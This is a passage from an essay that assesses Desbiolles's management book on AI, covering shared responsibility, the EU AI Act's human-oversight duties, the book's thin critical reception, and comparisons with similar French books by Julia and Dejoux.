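An analyst who approves a recommendation in 16 seconds has formally made the decision. Baudel proposes a stricter test, which is to ask who could have made an informed, unforced decision that would have changed the outcome. By that test, responsibility for a missed fraud often lies largely with whoever set the pace of work. Desbiolles's promise to the advisers in Quebec is also incomplete by that test, because besides evidence they need time to read it and permission to disagree.

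### Who makes the choices

Like Lefebvre, Guillaume Carbou, who teaches communication at the University of Bordeaux, disputes the idea that everything depends on how people use AI. In *En finir avec la neutralité de l'IA* (2025), he argues that designers build particular uses into a tool. He is answering defenders of that idea, who often compare AI to a knife, which can cut a potato or threaten someone. Twitter's short messages, for example, encouraged punchy, sarcastic debate whatever any one user intended, and ChatGPT's speed, chat format and apparent omniscience encourage constant use.

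Carbou then asks whether employees with productivity targets will be free to write their emails and reports without AI. If an adviser can meet her hourly target for replies only by accepting the software's suggestions, telling her to use her judgement isn't much help. Carbou also argues that people lose skills when they hand them over to tools. This matters for oversight because an adviser who stops looking up insurance rules may lose the knowledge she needs to spot a wrong answer. Carbou has no measurements of this in banks, but the risk is plausible, and a satisfaction survey would miss it.

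Some of his other arguments are too broad. He says that any use of AI helps to sustain mines, factories and power grids, but this is also true of email, and it gives a bank little help in choosing between AI tools.

Desbiolles can fairly reply that he doesn't treat AI as a neutral object, because his "we" includes creators and trainers as well as users. He also thinks a bad education produces a badly behaved system, which implies that choices made before anyone uses it will shape the results. But his title gives a different impression by addressing a single "you", and none of his four human roles is an employer who sets targets and decides whether staff may refuse the tool.

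The choices of developers and employers don't relieve users of all responsibility. In *L’IA, l’éthique et la théorie des baïonnettes intelligentes*, Boullier and Jean (2024) argue that responsibility should be shared along the whole chain rather than placed on the end user alone. They borrow the French legal doctrine of "intelligent bayonets", under which a soldier is a thinking person and can't excuse an obviously illegal act by saying he obeyed orders. They argue that engineers should likewise find out what their work is for and answer for their part in it.

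The doctrine suits flagrant cases better than ordinary ones. Few engineers are ordered to build something obviously illegal. They choose a default setting or a set of training examples, and the harm appears later in someone else's workplace. Cailleba (2021), in *La responsabilité au cœur de l’IA*, warns that with so many participants, the designer, the supplier and the user can each accept a small share of the responsibility and blame the others for the rest. Boullier and Jean's best practical example is Microsoft's promise in September 2023 to bear the cost of copyright claims arising from its Copilot assistant. The promise gave the company a direct reason to control the quality of what it sold.

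### What the law asks of each side

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance. A tool that sorts customers' emails would normally not be high-risk.

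| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Data | Meet quality standards for training data | Use relevant and representative input data, where it controls them |
| Information | Supply instructions, including the system's limits | Follow the instructions and tell workers before using the system at work |
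| After launch | Monitor performance and correct faults | Monitor use, keep logs, and suspend the system if it poses a serious risk |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of it. In the IBM evidence, the reminder that the algorithm was right only 75% of the time did not improve people's accuracy, so awareness may not help much.

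Article 26 adds duties for the employer. An adviser without the authority to overrule a credit model can't provide the oversight the article requires. The article doesn't mention time, though one could argue that an analyst with 16 seconds lacks the "necessary support". The draft of the Act called the organisation the "user", and the final version calls it the "deployer", which makes it harder to confuse the bank with the employee using the system.

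Some banks will have both sets of duties. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool in its own Cognitive Factory and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer, even if IBM supplied components.

The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, but the start date for Articles 14 and 26 is less settled. They were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The two articles may therefore not yet bind a bank in December 2026.

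Legislators can also keep some decisions away from machines altogether. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, notes that French law rules out court decisions based on automated processing. CNIL considers such systems unsuited to decisions that depend on ethics, social context and long-term effects. Where the law allows AI with human oversight, *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), written for CNIL's research lab, identifies two obstacles to effective oversight: users' biases about when to trust the system, and the opacity of its suggestions.

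The Quebec regulator that once hosted Desbiolles now has a guideline on AI in financial institutions. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, according to Insurance Portal's *Advisors must manage the risks of artificial intelligence*. The article warns advisers that their professional responsibility is at stake when they use AI tools without fully understanding the implications.

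## How the book was received

Independent reviews of *L'IA sera ce que tu en feras* are hard to find. None has turned up in the French business dailies, in the banking and insurance trade press or on reader sites such as Babelio. Nearly all the public comment on the book comes from people and organizations with a reason to praise it: Desbiolles, his publisher, a shop that sells it, a conference that booked him as a speaker and the business school he attended.

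The book may have succeeded despite the lack of reviews. Newspapers review few management guides, and an executive who speaks at conferences and teaches managers can find readers without reviews. Dunod published a second book by Desbiolles in 2023, so the first presumably did well enough. But Dunod may also have wanted him for his senior post at IBM and his ready audience of clients. Sales figures would be better evidence of how the book did.

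### Publisher's copy and author interviews

Dunod's summary, in the English version on the website of the shop Leobotics, describes Desbiolles as demystifying AI "with rigor and humor". This is sales copy, and no reviewer has vouched for either quality. Leobotics, which sells the book for €16, lists it under robot books for adults and robot books for children and tags it "IT management", but only the tag fits. The shop shows no customer ratings.

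The French defence ministry's library catalogue also lists Desbiolles's book, under Dewey number 006.3, which places it with computing rather than management. Libraries buy books for many reasons, so we can't tell from the listing what anyone at the ministry thought of it.

Desbiolles discussed the book at length in an undated interview on The CPOstrategy Podcast, whose title is *IBM* followed by the book's subtitle. The podcast is for senior procurement staff, who choose their companies' suppliers, so his listeners were potential IBM customers. The podcast's makers introduced him by his IBM posts, including a seat on IBM France's executive board.

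Two profiles from February 2024 mention the book in passing. World AI Cannes, a conference where Desbiolles spoke about generative AI in banking, said he "aims at demystifying the new rules of the game" between people and machines. KEDGE BS Alumni described his two titles as "major books" that aim to demystify AI. Neither organisation gave a reason for its praise or mentioned any of the ten rules. Dunod, the conference and the school all used the verb "demystify", so they may well have worked from the same publicity material, in which case their endorsements are not independent.

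### The "French Doctor Watson"

Biographies of Desbiolles often mention his *Forbes* nickname, which can't have been a judgment of the book because it is older. Annales des Mines printed the nickname in February 2019, six months before Dunod published *L'IA sera ce que tu en feras*. Five years later, World AI Cannes and KEDGE repeated it in short profiles that also list his books, so a reader could easily mistake it for praise of his writing.

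The original *Forbes* article has not been found, and none of the three biographies gives its date, writer or edition. *Forbes* publishes work by its own journalists, columns by outside contributors and articles that companies pay for. The nickname would carry some weight if it came from a reporter who had looked into his projects, but almost none if it came from a sponsored article.

The phrase is a pun on Sherlock Holmes's companion and IBM's product. It described his job fairly, but it isn't evidence that his advice was good.

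### Two French books for similar readers

Desbiolles was one of several French authors explaining AI to worried non-specialists at the time. The engineer Luc Julia (2019) wrote *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") for a wider public with the novelist Ondine Khayat. In its summary, the publisher addresses people who understand nothing about AI or fear that nasty robots will take over, and blames a huge misunderstanding that began at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the summer workshop that gave the field its name. According to Interstices, a French website about computing research, the title is a provocation, and Julia's point is that today's AI is a powerful tool but very different from the AI of science fiction.

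Julia and Desbiolles both object to the phrase "artificial intelligence". Desbiolles changes only the first word, to "augmented", while Julia denies that artificial intelligence exists and prefers to speak of tools. Julia's position is better protection against a salesman's exaggerations, but it is less help to a manager who has to decide when staff should trust a tool they already have.

The closer rival is *Ce sera l'IA et/ou moi* ("It will be AI and/or me"), by Cécile Dejoux, a professor of management, which Vuibert published in 2020. The "or" in the title is crossed out in red, leaving "and". Dejoux writes for managers who will have to work with AI specialists, and she describes what AI already does at work before explaining how to take part in an AI project. She argues that a project succeeds only if it includes someone who knows the business and can work in an AI team. Crédit Mutuel's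 reliance on its own experts supports this view.

| | Desbiolles | Julia | Dejoux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and year | Dunod, 2019 | First, 2019 | Vuibert, 2020 |
| Length | 145 pages | 287 pages | 208 pages |
| Author's background | IBM executive | Industry engineer | Management professor |
| Main readers | Managers | General public | Managers and their teams |
| Approach | Ten rules drawn from examples | Correcting a misunderstanding about AI | Interviews, case studies and workshops |

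In her last part, Dejoux introduces the idea of "technological doubt". She writes that managers and their staff have traditionally based their relationship on trust, authority, competence or the law, but that nobody can trust an AI absolutely. Her idea is more useful than Desbiolles's complaint about reluctance to change, because it makes doubt part of the job. She applies her argument to accountants, consultants and salespeople, and expects AI to transform their work without replacing them.

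### What reviewers valued in Dejoux's book

Unlike Desbiolles's book, Dejoux's has at least two independent reviews. Neither reviewer discusses Desbiolles, so their reviews can't replace the missing reviews of his book, but they show what readers of this kind of guide looked for.

The first is *Ce sera l'IA et/ou moi* (2020), a two-page reading note from Syntec Numérique, a trade body for France's digital companies. Its staff liked the interviews and case studies because they made each argument concrete and showed that AI was already common at work. They also liked the scannable codes that link to video interviews, and the closing workshops, including one on rethinking your own job with AI. They recommended the book to anyone who wants to take up the opportunities AI offers.

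Syntec Numérique's note has a heading for what the staff liked but none for what they disliked, and its suggestions for going further include the trade body's own AI breakfasts. Syntec Numérique had no stake in Dejoux's sales, but its members sell digital technology and gain when managers are less afraid of it. Its praise is good evidence that the book is practical, but weaker evidence that its claims are correct.

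Psyché and Grosrey (2021) are more demanding in their academic review, *Cécile Dejoux, « Ce sera l’IA ou et moi »*, but they also admire the clear language and the testimony from the field, which Dejoux gathered in countries from China to the United States. They think the glossary, workshops and online course make the book a good teaching tool, and that people well outside its intended audience could learn from it. Valéry Psyché works on educational technology at Université TÉLUQ in Quebec, so her approval of the teaching material is some evidence of its quality.

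Their main complaint is that Dejoux treats ethics as secondary. She has a chapter on "questions that scare people", but they say she hardly takes a position on the environment, job losses, data security or bias. She lists facts, or writes that "the debate is open". They also wanted her to engage with philosophers who criticise technology, such as Martin Heidegger, Jürgen Habermas, Jacques Ellul and Éric Sadin. Discussing Heidegger is a lot to ask of a manager's guide. The complaint about open debates is stronger, because a manager may soon have to decide whether to let software rank job applicants, and learning that people disagree about it won't help much.

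They also find mistakes in the technical explanations. Dejoux never shows how the algorithms work, and in places she presents deep learning as a different kind of AI from machine learning. Machine learning covers all methods that learn from examples, and deep learning is the branch that uses neural networks with many layers. The error could lead a manager to conclude that a "deep learning" product doesn't depend on the quality of its examples.

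Psyché and Grosrey object to the book's determined optimism and its many English loanwords, which they think bring in other people's assumptions along with their vocabulary. The charge of optimism is only partly fair. In a passage that Syntec Numérique quotes, Dejoux warns that the coming automation "risks being extremely violent", although she immediately adds that managers and staff have a way to respond. Psyché and Grosrey conclude that the limits they found are not defects, and they call the book a tremendous way to learn about AI.

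Desbiolles's 2019 article is open to two of the same criticisms. He urges the financial sector to "leverager" AI, and he mixes "time to market", "front to back", "skills" and "empowerment" into his French. He also spells out NLP as "neuro-linguistic programming", a self-help technique from the 1970s. In AI, NLP stands for natural language processing, software that handles human language, which was the core of the product he sold. An editor may have introduced the mistake, and it may not appear in the book. But an expert reviewer would have caught this kind of mistake, and no expert seems to have reviewed the book.

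### Teaching, citations and a prize

Academic citations of the book are as hard to find as reviews. It is missing from two reading lists where it might have appeared. Psyché and Grosrey's bibliography includes AI researcher Yann Le Cun's 2019 book *Quand la machine apprend* and a Dunod title on digital culture. Syntec Numérique's list includes books by Aurélie Jean and Alexandre Barillet. Both lists are short, so the omission is only slight evidence that Desbiolles's book had not become a standard reference by 2021.

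According to World AI Cannes, Desbiolles teaches AI and data transformation on executive courses, including the executive MBA at HEC, a leading French business school. Nothing shows that his book is a set text on these courses. Before the book came out, Annales des Mines reported that he was already lecturing and sitting on teaching committees at institutions including Université Paris Dauphine and Mines de Paris.

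The only award connected with Desbiolles's writing went to his second book, *Humain ou IA ?*, written with Colombet. It won the 2024 InCyber book prize in the general-public category. The prize is named after the InCyber Forum, a cybersecurity conference held in Lille. The award is the clearest outside recognition of Desbiolles as an author, but it was for a co-written book centred on an experiment and published almost four years after *L'IA sera ce que tu en feras*.
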